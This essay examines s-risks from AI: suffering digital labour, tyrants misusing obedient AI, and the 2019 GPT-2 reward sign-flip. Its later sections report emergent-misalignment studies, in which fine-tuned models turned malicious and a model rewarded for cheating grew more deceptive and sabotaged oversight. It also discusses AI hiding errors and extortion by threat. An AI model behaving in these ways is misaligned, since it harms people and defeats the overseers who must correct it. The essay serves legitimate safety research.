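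If an AI did find some use for pain, even a rare use could be enough for an s-risk. One estimate is that a single star could support 10^25 minds. A billionth of that capacity would support 10^16 workers, over a million times the present human population. If each were in pain for only one second a day, about 116 billion would be in pain at any given moment.

How much of this labour an AI would use depends on its goal. In Gloor's scenarios for uncontrolled AI, the suffering comes from the AI's machinery, research and strategic calculations, and little of it is in the things the AI directly aims to produce. A paperclip maximiser has an incentive to keep these activities small because they use resources that could become paperclips. A "paperclip protector", whose only goal is to keep a single paperclip safe, has almost no other use for its resources. If it never judges the paperclip safe enough,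 it could devote whole galaxies to defence and to simulations of possible enemies. Gloor thinks an AI whose only goal is its own reward signal would behave similarly, so he considers safety work on reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn from rewards, especially promising. He concedes that paperclip protectors might be easier to bargain with, and might end up making paperclips for a maximiser in exchange for something that serves their own goal.

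Two kinds of research would help settle whether e is positive. Sotala and Gloor call for work on the biological and algorithmic basis of suffering, which could establish whether simple learning programs can suffer or only systems with an elaborate self-model. Engineers would then have to compare systems that meet the conditions for suffering with systems that don't, to see whether the second group performs as well at the same tasks. They can't make this comparison until the first question is answered, because they wouldn't know which systems belong in which group.

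If the painful design were only slightly better, a very weak preference against suffering would be enough to make an AI choose the painless one. Christiano made the same point about sparing humanity, which might take only a trillionth of an AI's resources. But the preference would have to cover the beings that would suffer. An AI that cared only about humans, or about minds enough like theirs, could look after every living person and still use other creatures that suffer to run its factories.

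## The view that human rulers are the likeliest source

If developers learned to make AI systems do what their operators want, many of the accidents described so far would become less likely. But an obedient AI would be as useful to a tyrant as to anyone else. The writer who made the equal-bits argument thinks s-risks are quite likely if researchers solve alignment and the wrong people control the technology, such as a xenophobic or authoritarian government. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on LessWrong, likewise suggests that the worst futures may come from people who misuse obedient AI.

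This view depends on someone managing to build what researchers call an intent-aligned AI, one that tries to do what its operator wants, whatever that is. If alignment fails, a tyrant loses control of the AI like everyone else, so people who are sure it will fail have little reason to worry about tyrants in particular.

### An order in plain words

In the earlier example, builders had to encode all 10,000 bits of V or -V. The builders of an intent-aligned AI instead have to encode a disposition to work out what the operator means and do it. That may be just as hard, but they only have to do it once, and the result works for any operator. The operator then supplies the goal in ordinary language. "Help everyone to flourish." and "Punish my enemies forever." are each 26 characters long, or 208 bits at the usual eight bits per character. Whoever gives the second order doesn't need to understand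 pain, because the AI can fill in the details using its own model of what hurts people.

A utopia and a hell are still about equally easy to specify, but this is no longer reassuring, because which one the AI builds depends on what the person instructing it wants.

Developers can also train AI to follow written principles, as Anthropic does, and such an AI might refuse to torment anyone. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* predicts that this will help only if reasonable people choose the principles, since a fanatic who controlled the training could use a holy book or *Mein Kampf* instead. A dictator without his own leading AI company might steal a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and retrain it.

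### Sadism, punishment and indifference

Some rulers enjoy cruelty. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) discusses people who score very high on at least some of the four "Dark Tetrad" traits. Machiavellian people manipulate others and care little about morality. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance and crave admiration. Psychopaths are bold, callous and impulsive, and feel little guilt. Sadists take pleasure in other people's pain. The traits tend to occur together and seem fairly stable over a lifetime. Only sadism makes suffering attractive in itself, but the other three may help a sadist gain power and remove scruples that would restrain him.

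Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and ordered their deaths filmed. His minister Albert Speer said Hitler watched the film over and over. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Mao enjoyed watching torture. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that judging the personality of someone long dead is always uncertain.

It is also hard to find out how common such people are among the powerful. Mild forms of these traits are widespread, but psychologists have studied psychopathy mainly in prisons, which leaves out people who avoid getting caught. A callous person with good self-control has little reason to see a therapist and benefits from seeming kind. Althaus and Baumann think the traits may be unusually common among business, military and political leaders, because people who have them often want power and may be better at getting it.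 They recommend developing tests that a clever person can't fake, so institutions could screen candidates for important positions.

A second kind of ruler believes that his victims deserve to suffer. *David Althaus's Shortform* calls this belief perhaps even more worrying than sadism, because a fanatic may think it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers and may count everyone outside his ideology as a wrongdoer. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines a fanatic as someone who is absolutely certain, divides humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and is willing to use any means. Martin Luther King had strong convictions but was not a fanatic by this definition, because he remained open to evidence, looked for allies across racial lines and rejected violence.

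Belief in punishment could also cause suffering on a larger scale than sadism could. A sadist enjoys the suffering he knows about, so a few prisoners may satisfy him, but someone who wants justice has no such reason to stop before all the guilty have suffered. The essay similarly argues that moral aims in general tend to demand more resources than selfish ones, and assumes that most selfish people would be content with a galaxy or two.

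Victory over the fanatic's enemies would not necessarily end the punishment. Followers sometimes compete to prove their loyalty by demanding harsher measures, as they did during the Reign of Terror in France and Mao's Cultural Revolution. If calling for a quick execution makes someone look like a traitor, the movement can keep finding new people to punish.

In the essay's most unusual scenario, a religious ruler might want to build a hell to make his scriptures come true. Its writers know of no serious theologian who has proposed this, and they expect that most would consider the idea blasphemous. Even without an order, an AI that was extremely eager to please might build the hell its user expected to exist and present it as God's work.

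A third kind of ruler doesn't care whether his subjects suffer. Greed was the main motive for the atrocities in the Congo under King Leopold II of Belgium, which the essay includes among the ten worst since 1800. A future ruler of this kind might run digital minds to get the most work out of them. Any suffering would be incidental in Baumann's sense, arising only if pain were useful. People who cared about the victims could pay him to stop. They could offer a sadist other pleasures, but a fanatic might see any bargain over punishment as a betrayal of his faith.

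Real rulers often combine these motives. Stalin's secret police tortured hundreds of thousands of people into confessing to invented treason, and it is hard to say how much of this came from cruelty, belief or policy.

### The record of mass killing

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. It attributes 69% of the deaths from mass violence in that period to fanatical actors and less than 3% to democracies. These figures depend on many judgement calls, such as splitting the Second World War into three entries. They exclude accidental famines and epidemics because the essay's purpose is to learn what powerful people aim at. It predicts that as technology gives people more control over the world, fewer disasters will be accidents and more will reflect what someone wanted.

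Political instability, poverty and old grievances also contributed to these atrocities. Althaus and Baumann add that historians may be quicker to notice dark traits in leaders who did great harm. Still, they think a leader's personality matters, at least in autocracies. Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, for example, came to power in rather autocratic systems but adopted comparatively beneficial policies.

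Death tolls are a poor guide to whether such rulers would cause astronomical suffering. The Nazis wanted Europe's Jews dead, and a regime with that aim and better technology would come closer to causing extinction than endless suffering. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried to start a global pandemic to "redeem" humanity. Dark traits could also lead to extinction because people who take extreme risks are more likely to ignore warning signs while developing AI.

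The better evidence that rulers might create a hell comes from fanatical regimes. The essay observes that the suffering in Nazi camps, the Gulag and the Khmer Rouge's prisons often went beyond what deterrence or interrogation required, which suggests that punishment was partly an end in itself. Until now, death has limited how much any victim could suffer. A ruler with the same wish to punish could remove that limit if AI could keep victims alive indefinitely or run copies of their minds.

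### How many people would want it

To test the objection that hardly anyone wants other people to suffer forever, the essay uses a survey of adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. One question asked whether people should create hell, if it didn't exist, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Because many participants contradicted themselves in other answers, the analysis counted only those who agreed, chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved this.

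Between 11% and 14% of participants in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. If a regime kept 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, in unbearable pain for a hundred million years, their total suffering would equal that of the entire present population kept in such pain for a million years.

These results probably overstate how many people would act on such a belief. Only 1,084 of the 3,082 people surveyed met the inclusion criteria, the samples were not representative, and some online participants click through questions to earn money faster. Agreeing with a statement about hell also has no consequences for the respondent. But agreement correlated only modestly with sadism (0.25), so many of the people who agreed may not have been unusually cruel. This supports Althaus's distinction between enjoying suffering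 and thinking that others deserve it.

How much these percentages matter depends on how many people share power. If 10% of possible rulers wanted a hell, a single ruler picked at random would have a 10% chance of wanting one. If five rulers were picked independently and all had to agree, the chance would be one in 100,000. However, the leaders of a fanatical party usually share an ideology, so five of them may provide little more protection than one. A ruler who likes the idea of hell in a questionnaire might also feel differently when faced with real people, although an AI could spare him from seeing them.

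### Whether a ruler would change his mind

A ruler who lived for centuries and had a superintelligent adviser might come to regret his cruelty. Some alignment proposals try to build in this kind of change by having AI serve what people would want if they knew more, had thought longer and were more like the people they wish to be. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* doubts that this would help with fanatics, because many of them wish to be more devout and unwavering, and consider it heresy to revise a revealed truth.

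It gives the example of a theocrat who obtains superintelligent AI in 2040. He has had thousands of people tortured and killed. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that had his interests at heart might decide to spare him this and change the world to fit his beliefs instead.

The example assumes that his comfort matters more to him than the truth. He might disagree if asked, since he presumably thinks his beliefs are true and that an honest inquiry would confirm them. An AI that took him at his word would have to tell him what it found. The essay says that many fanatics are ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty, and that many can eventually reform.

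But a ruler could make reform impossible before he had second thoughts. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests that people may eventually be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences precisely. A religious zealot might give himself unshakeable faith, and a party member might do the same to prove his loyalty. A merely selfish ruler would have less reason to do this, because he has no doctrine to protect.

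### What a permanent regime requires

Forethought offers some reasons why no regime has lasted forever. Rulers die, they can't fully control what their successors value, and they can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after they die. Rebellions, foreign enemies and new technologies also disrupt their plans. A permanent regime would need a goal that persists, AI that enforces it, and no rival able to overturn it.

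Forethought takes its definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that time and is much less uncertain afterwards. A regime could therefore change its leaders or its laws and still be locked in to a narrow range of futures.

To make a goal persist, a ruler could write a constitution and train an AI to understand and enforce it. He would store copies of the AI in several places so that no single accident could destroy it. The AIs that handled daily government might drift as they learned, and he could reload the original to check them. Forethought compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. A ruler could also preserve his values by preserving himself. If Stalin had been able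 to upload his mind, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army.

Enforcement may already be the easiest part. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, internal protest has never overthrown the most totalitarian and fanatical regimes. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. AI police and soldiers would make resistance harder. They might also become unnecessary, because Forethought expects a ruler with advanced technology to design subjects who sincerely support him. Such subjects might be perfectly content, in which case the regime would be permanent without being an s-risk, whereas a ruler who wanted to punish people would need subjects who suffered. Even a regime with contented subjects could be a great loss. Fundamentalists have objected to music and to most books, and a government that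 shared such views might forbid most of what could make a future good.

The last requirement is that no outsider can overturn the regime. A world government would have no outsiders, apart from possible aliens. A smaller regime could survive if defence remained much easier than attack. North Korea has an economy of only about $30 billion, but other countries leave it alone partly because of the damage it could do to them. Some outsiders might also see intervention as a kind of colonialism, or not care enough about suffering far away. The essay predicts that fanatics will disappear rather than conquer everything, because dogmatism tends to hold back science and fanatics have little economic power today. The three governments it considers clearly fanatical (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan) control about 0.5% of the world's economic output. But it argues that fanatics might keep a small share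 of the future indefinitely, and that even 1% of the accessible universe could contain astronomical suffering.

We can put the objection from history in numbers. If a regime has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting a thousand years is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. For an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to reduce the yearly risk to about 1 in 1.4 million, and nothing in the history of governments suggests that this is possible.

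The governments that have collapsed all depended on mortal rulers and human soldiers. If there is a 5% chance that AI will reduce a regime's yearly risk of collapse practically to zero, that regime has at least about a 5% chance of lasting almost indefinitely, however many earlier ones have fallen. The dispute is therefore about how likely AI is to remove the old causes of collapse, and past collapses are little evidence about that. Forethought is not confident that any of these technologies will arrive, but it expects events this century to reduce the variance in how good the long-run future will be by about a third, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

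### Coups and gradual disempowerment

Lenin, Mao and the leaders of the Iranian Revolution took power by force, and Hitler attempted a coup before coming to office by other means. Coups have usually required the cooperation of soldiers and officials. If AI systems did those jobs, a few people who controlled the systems might not need anyone else's consent. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* considers this danger especially serious in the United States, where a few companies have the most advanced AI.

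The essay suggests that AI might also let people seize power mainly through manipulation, with little bloodshed, which would tempt some who would never start a violent revolt. Fanatics and malevolent people might then be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup. They would differ more in what they did after a successful one, since an ambitious but otherwise ordinary usurper would probably keep some humility and concern for others.

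*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a bad outcome that nobody chooses. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. AI could take over these roles one at a time. Each replacement might make sense to those who decided on it, but institutions would gradually lose their reasons to look after people, and people would lose the means to pressure institutions.

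Competition might be enough to make this permanent, even without a ruler whose goal persisted, because a country that kept humans in charge could fall behind those that didn't. People might end up poor and powerless, or even die out if they could no longer secure food and land. But nobody in this process has a reason to make them suffer. It would become an s-risk only if the economy that replaced them used minds that suffer.

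### How much the AI must know

Extinction, lock-in and a hell require different kinds of knowledge, even when a ruler wants all three.

| Aim | What the AI must know about people | If the AI is slightly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kill everyone | What keeps people alive | A few people may survive |
| Keep power by force | Who might rebel, and how to stop them | Some plots may go unnoticed |
| Keep power over subjects designed to be loyal | How to shape what they want | Some subjects may turn against the regime |
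| Torment known enemies | What hurts them, and how to keep them alive | Most of the suffering remains |
| Create the worst future by human standards | Everything in V | The result is less bad than it could have been |

A dictator's AI has to predict what people will do, but not what would make their lives go well. Secret police managed to predict behaviour with informers and paper files. A lock-in may still require some understanding of values, depending on what the ruler wants to preserve. For example, an AI that enforced a religious constitution would have to recognise heresy in new books. It would need to master one doctrine, which is much less than all of V.

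Tormenting known enemies also takes much less than V, because the ruler can point to them. He would need a theory of consciousness only if he wanted to punish copies of them on computers. In that case, an AI that understood what he wanted would try to find out whether the copies could suffer before making them.

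## Do AI systems hold a model of values that could be inverted?

An AI that obeyed a tyrant would get most of its skill at cruelty from its own model of what hurts people. If capable AI systems learn such a model in ordinary training, nobody has to write out the 10,000 bits of V. A builder could refer to "whatever your model of human values ranks highest", or change "highest" to "lowest". The equal-bits argument would then be much less reassuring, and the remaining difficulty would be getting the AI to pursue the outcome those words describe.

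### What language models changed

Researchers at MIRI used to illustrate the danger of AI with stories about instructions carried out in ways that missed their point. In an essay by Yudkowsky, you wish for your mother to get further from the centre of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the *Fantasia* scene where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

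In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that language models should have changed MIRI's mind about part of the problem. He distinguishes between producing an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person and getting an AI to care about maximising it. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to ask a successor whether any outcome was good or bad and use its answers as an adequate "human value function". He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

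According to Barnett's summary, Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger reply that they always expected a smart AI to understand human values and thought the hard part was making it care. Soares had written that the alignment problem is mostly about "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", and much less about choosing what to point it at. MIRI's technical agenda also distinguished understanding from caring, giving the example of people who use contraceptives even though they know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

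Barnett agrees that MIRI never expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values. But he thinks its researchers expected the first task to be hard. He quotes a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language so well before it could match humans in science.

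Barnett distinguishes between understanding human values and reporting them in a usable form. An AI that only understood them might lie about them or stay silent. If people can query a function that reports them, they can also connect it to another program and negate its output. So the stronger Barnett's argument is, the easier it has become to specify both a good future and its reverse.

Soares's reply still offers some reassurance, because if the hard part is making an AI pursue any chosen goal, that difficulty applies to V, -V and S alike. But this protection would end for all three goals at about the same time. If a sentence can specify either a utopia or a suffering maximiser, there would be almost no period in which builders could specify only the second. What an AI pursues would then depend mostly on who first learns to give it a chosen goal and what they want.

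A learned function may also be too rough for a powerful optimiser. Critics of Barnett's argument replied that the harder an AI optimises, the more exact its objective has to be. This is the extremal Goodhart problem again, and it applies whether the AI is looking for the best world or the worst. An AI searching for the world description that a language model rates lowest might find a garbled string of text that describes nothing bad. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand much better than human judgement. He points out that Yudkowsky has said he isn't asking for perfect alignment, only for an AI that doesn't kill literally everyone. An imprecise objective could likewise be enough for people who wanted to create a crude hell.

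### The reversed reward of 2019

Programmers at OpenAI once accidentally reversed a learned model of human preferences. They were training GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive tone (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). Paid labellers read four continuations at a time and picked the best. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives any continuation a score, r. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-2 so that its text scored highly.

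Optimising the score alone tends to produce nonsense that happens to please the reward model. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from ordinary English, so that the full reward was

R = r − βK,

where K is the logarithm of how much more likely the adjusted model is to write the text than the original model was, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Text that the original model would almost never have written has a large K if the adjusted model writes it often.

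Someone reorganising the code introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues write that this would usually produce incoherent text, but that the same bug flipped the sign of the penalty too. Their explanation makes sense if one flip applied to the whole of R, including the penalty, and the other restored the penalty's original sign. The invented scores below, with β = 0.1, show the effect.

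| Continuation | r | K | Intended: r − 0.1K | Whole reward flipped: −r + 0.1K | Penalty flipped back: −r − 0.1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 2 | 1 | 1.9 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| Sexually explicit | −3 | 2 | −3.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 40 | −5.0 | 5.0 | −3.0 |

With the whole reward flipped, the model produces gibberish because it earns points for abandoning English. With the penalty for abandoning English restored, the best strategy is to write fluent text that people dislike as much as possible. The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and GPT-2 soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers remarked that the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep during the training, so they discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggested that letting any labeller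 halt the training could have prevented it, and compared this to the Andon cord used to stop the production line in Toyota's factories.

This was a small-scale case of Tomasik's SignFlip, since the program kept its skill and pursued the reverse of what people had asked for. It also bears on the Arbital reader's doubt that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they disvalue. The labellers only picked their favourite of four texts, yet the reward model learned which texts they were least likely to pick.

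But the output was the worst possible only according to r. Most people don't think pornography is the worst thing there is, and r ranked it last because of the labelling instructions. A reversed AI would pursue whatever its builders' ranking put last, which is why Yudkowsky wants to keep full human values out of early systems.

### How likely a repeat would be

The LessWrong user Anirandis asked whether the bug showed that a hyperexistential catastrophe was more likely than people had assumed. One respondent put the probability near zero, arguing that a reversed sign would produce a hell only if the AI had a correct description of human values and was very good at optimising, with nearly everything about it right except one bit. Otherwise it would just use people as fuel and building material. The respondent also thought that programmers already look out for reversed signs and are more likely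 to miss a subtler flaw.

Someone else argued that people would switch the AI off before it learned enough to stop them, as OpenAI had done. But according to OpenAI's paper, nobody interrupted the training, so this isn't an example of people catching an error in time. The error did no harm because the program could only write text.

One participant thought there was less than a one-in-a-million chance that a blank-slate AI, trained on the reverse of the intended objective, would kill everyone before anyone noticed a problem. They had made this mistake many times, and the system had simply failed to learn. They didn't go lower only because very small probabilities need careful handling. They thought this kind of bug was possible if programmers instead gave an explicit goal to an AI that already knew a great deal about the world and took the goal literally. But they seriously doubted that anyone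 would build AI that way, and said that if people did, the real worry would be the general difficulty of specifying goals.

Another participant would at first have said about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, though they reconstructed this figure afterward because they hadn't had a specific number in mind. The argument that people would notice and switch the AI off lowered their estimate to about 1 in 30,000.

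A further comment defended a probability of at least one in a million by pointing out that the error had already happened once, in an important system at a major company. Future developers would probably be more careful, according to the comment, but this would lower the probability only about tenfold. The reply was that the bug would probably happen again but have little effect on the world.

These estimates are hard to compare because the participants didn't say how many training runs their estimates covered. Suppose the bug occurs in one large run in a hundred, and goes unnoticed until it is too late in one of every 10,000 such cases. The risk is then one in a million per run, but about one in 10,000 over a hundred runs. The one-in-a-million estimate was for extinction, so the probability of astronomical suffering would be lower still if most reversed systems merely killed people.

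The blank-slate estimate doesn't fit even GPT-2, the system that prompted the question. GPT-2 had already learned English from a large collection of web pages before OpenAI began training it on human preferences, so it could still write fluently when the sign of its reward was reversed. Developers of later language models have generally kept this order, training for broad knowledge first and rewarding particular behaviour afterwards. A reversed reward would therefore act on a system that already knew a lot about people, though someone might still notice the results.

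People in the discussion disagreed about when the error would be most dangerous. Anirandis came to think that developers would probably catch it before releasing an AI, and worried more about errors after release. In an example Gwern had suggested, a programmer changes the meaning of a true-or-false setting in a database without updating the programs that use it, and a system that is still learning starts to minimize its target. This requires a system that keeps learning from a reward after release. If developers use the reward only during training, flipping its sign afterwards has no effect.

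Others thought training was the more dangerous time, because that is when an AI learns fastest and first becomes capable of serious harm. Computing hardware is expensive, so companies have a reason to keep training overnight even if no one is awake. Another worry was that a reversed AI might hide the error until its release. One reply was that deception takes time to learn, so a system with the wrong sign from the start would reveal the error before it learned to hide it. This argument is weaker if the reversal happens late in training, when the system may already know how to deceive people.

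Participants also disagreed about whether to do anything. One thought an extra hour reading the code could have prevented OpenAI's bug, which would make this a far easier problem than alignment. Another feared that lecturing AI researchers about reversed signs would mainly convince them that people who worry about AI are crazy, and do more harm than good.

### Training on bad code and bad advice

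In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that developers could also make a language model malicious without reversing any sign. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, by training it further on a small set of programming requests answered with code that had security flaws. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model then sometimes said it was willing to harm or kill people or wanted to take over the world, although nothing in the new examples mentioned such things. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

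Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that about 20% of answers were malicious on eight questions that Betley's team had selected for producing interesting behaviour, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. A comparison model trained on secure code didn't become misaligned, so the flaws in the code mattered, not just the extra training.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then tried other kinds of bad examples in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and trained separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Both kinds of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not. When a user asked for ten quick ways to get money, a copy trained on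 bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

The effect didn't depend on OpenAI's safety training, because it also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This may be because the obvious errors were often cartoonish and encouraged joke answers, which the researchers didn't count as misaligned.

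Reinforcement learning had the same effect on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Wang and colleagues rewarded it for inaccurate answers without showing it any examples. A reward is a single number, which conveys far less information than a written example. They concluded that broad misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it. After training, the model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona".

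### Features for a villain

Wang and colleagues looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features. Each feature is a direction in the space of possible activity, and researchers interpret it by looking at the texts that activate it most. The team compared the strength of 2.1 million features before and after the bad training, which gave them a thousand candidates. They then tested the candidates by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature to the model's activity while it writes. Ten features influenced misalignment most.

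The researchers named the most effective feature the "toxic persona". Quotations from morally dubious characters in GPT-4o's ordinary training text activate it. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions made them behave better. The researchers suggest that the model learned to imitate many characters, including bad ones, when it first learned from human writing. On their account, villains are likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens the model's imitation of a villain and brings out the villain's other behaviour too.

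Adding a feature instead of subtracting it reverses a sign, but the feature isn't V. A villain in a story usually wants money, power or revenge. He doesn't rank every possible world in exactly the reverse of the human order, and he may still care about some of the things other people value. An AI that imitates him has learned how people write about wickedness, which is much less than a complete model of what people value and dread. Nor is he trying to maximise suffering, although a sadistic character would come closer to that than a fraudster would.

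Several of the other features related to sarcasm and satire, and they affected different kinds of behaviour. The toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more crimes without making it less accurate about facts, whereas one of the sarcasm features did reduce its accuracy. If the model's conduct came from a single reversed ranking of outcomes, we might expect all these faults to appear together. There is also some evidence of a common cause, since the leading features resemble each other more than randomly chosen ones do. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite Jeremiah Giordani's finding that misaligned activity and the original model's representations share one alignment direction, with a similarity of 0.90 on a scale where 1 means identical. But a direction that separates good answers from bad ones needn't contain a detailed ranking of worlds.

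Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, add to the evidence that something is already present in the model before the narrow training. They recorded a model's internal activity as it read the test questions before that training, and from this they could predict the pattern of its alignment scores afterwards. They also confirmed that the misalignment varies widely from one question to another.

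### Replications and failures to replicate

Emergent misalignment doesn't occur in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 models that anyone can download. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences, had each model complete every sentence three times, and used another AI model to score the results from 0 to 10. In one sentence, someone the speaker trusted had betrayed them. A model trained on secure code wrote that the speaker ended the friendship. The same model trained on insecure code wrote that the speaker went after the traitor with a gun and wanted to hear him beg for his life before shooting.

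GPT-4o became misaligned again, with the largest increase in deception (23 percentage points). Of the 12 other models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs, and three more did in one run. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity.

The type of training data also matters. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models they trained became misaligned on their test. The test questions are about people's safety, and the models had just learned to disregard patients' safety, which makes the result less surprising. The result still helps explain why other teams have found strong effects in small models. For example, Wang and colleagues mention work by Edward Turner's team in which models with only 14 billion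 parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time.

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that developers can usually avoid this misalignment by stopping training earlier. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 steps and was no more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping in time preserved at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. This never worked with medical advice, because the misalignment appeared when the models were on average only 39% of the way through.

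The researchers couldn't inspect intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they made each training step much smaller. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept almost all of the coding skill. Zhang and colleagues also tried several training schedules, but found no strong case of a better-aligned model that fitted the training data equally well. The two results may be compatible, since a model can perform a task almost perfectly before it has finished fitting the examples. Still, developers shouldn't rely on a gentler training schedule without checking the resulting model.

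Unexpectedly, models that scored better on alignment beforehand deteriorated more. Schreiber and Goldstein take this as a sign that the training erodes existing good behaviour, but they acknowledge that some models may just change more under any further training. Neither explanation requires the model to have acquired a new goal.

### From malicious answers to a goal

Training on a few thousand examples can make some models malicious, and training on far fewer can undo most of the change. Wang and colleagues retrained the GPT-4o model that had learned insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code, which removed nearly all the misalignment on their main test. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. Some bad behaviour persisted on a wider set of tests. An agent with a stable goal of causing suffering would have reason to resist such correction.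 These models did not resist, but they had little opportunity to.

The tests also provide little evidence of competence. A model can recommend robbing a bank without being able to rob one, and it can finish a sentence about revenge without having a plan. An s-risk would require an AI to work consistently toward suffering for years, including long stretches of engineering before anyone suffers. A model that gives a malicious answer to one question in twenty would probably be of little use to someone who wanted to cause suffering on that scale, and who would do better to give an explicit order to an obedient AI.

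Training that rewards cheating seems closer to practical harm. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for cheating on real programming problems during training, it scored zero on their main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage human oversight. That could make an AI harder to control, which matters more for whether it takes over than for what it does afterwards.

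Researchers noticed the misalignment in these experiments because they were looking for it and the malicious answers were blatant. The toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. It also became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, whereas ordinary tests didn't detect misalignment until that share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

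OpenAI has missed such things before. Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o used inside the company sometimes suggested suicide to users who hadn't raised the subject, and that further training on harmless human writing made this worse. The researchers hope that monitoring a model's features will give early warning of unknown problems, but they admit that their own case was easy because they already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, had questions that reliably produced it, and were comparing two versions of a model separated by a short period of training.

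## Would powerful agents use suffering as a threat?

An extortionist can threaten to cause suffering without being cruel. It wants something else, such as territory or control of a computer network, and expects the target to give that up to prevent the suffering. If the target refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, people or digital minds suffer even though neither side wanted them to. This can happen without the stable malicious goal that was missing from the experiments on emergent misalignment.

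### What an extortionist has to know

An AI would need far less than a complete model of V to threaten a compassionate civilisation. It only has to find one thing that the civilisation would hate and that the AI can do with few resources. Similarly, a kidnapper needs to know that parents love their child, but not their tastes or their views on justice. The AI could learn what the civilisation hates from its laws against cruelty, like any other fact, so its designers wouldn't have to put anything about suffering into its goal.

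Anyone who cares about suffering wherever it occurs is also easy to threaten from a distance. An AI has to get past a rival's defences to destroy its cities, but it can create miserable minds on its own computers. It still has to convince the target that those minds suffer. If the target can't tell real suffering from fake, faking it would work just as well, and carrying out the threat might then hurt nobody.

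### A threat in numbers

Suppose an AI, A, demands a concession from B, an agent that hates suffering. These payoffs are invented, and 0 represents a world in which A never makes a threat.

| What happens | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| A threatens and B gives in | 10 | −10 |
| A threatens, B refuses and A backs down | 0 | 0 |
| A threatens, B refuses and A carries out the threat | −2 | −100 |

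Once B has refused, A would lose 2 by carrying out the threat, so it does better to back down. If B can predict this, it will refuse, and the threat is pointless. A can avoid this by committing in advance, for example by building a second AI that will carry out the threat automatically and that A can't recall. B then has to choose between losing 10 and losing 100.

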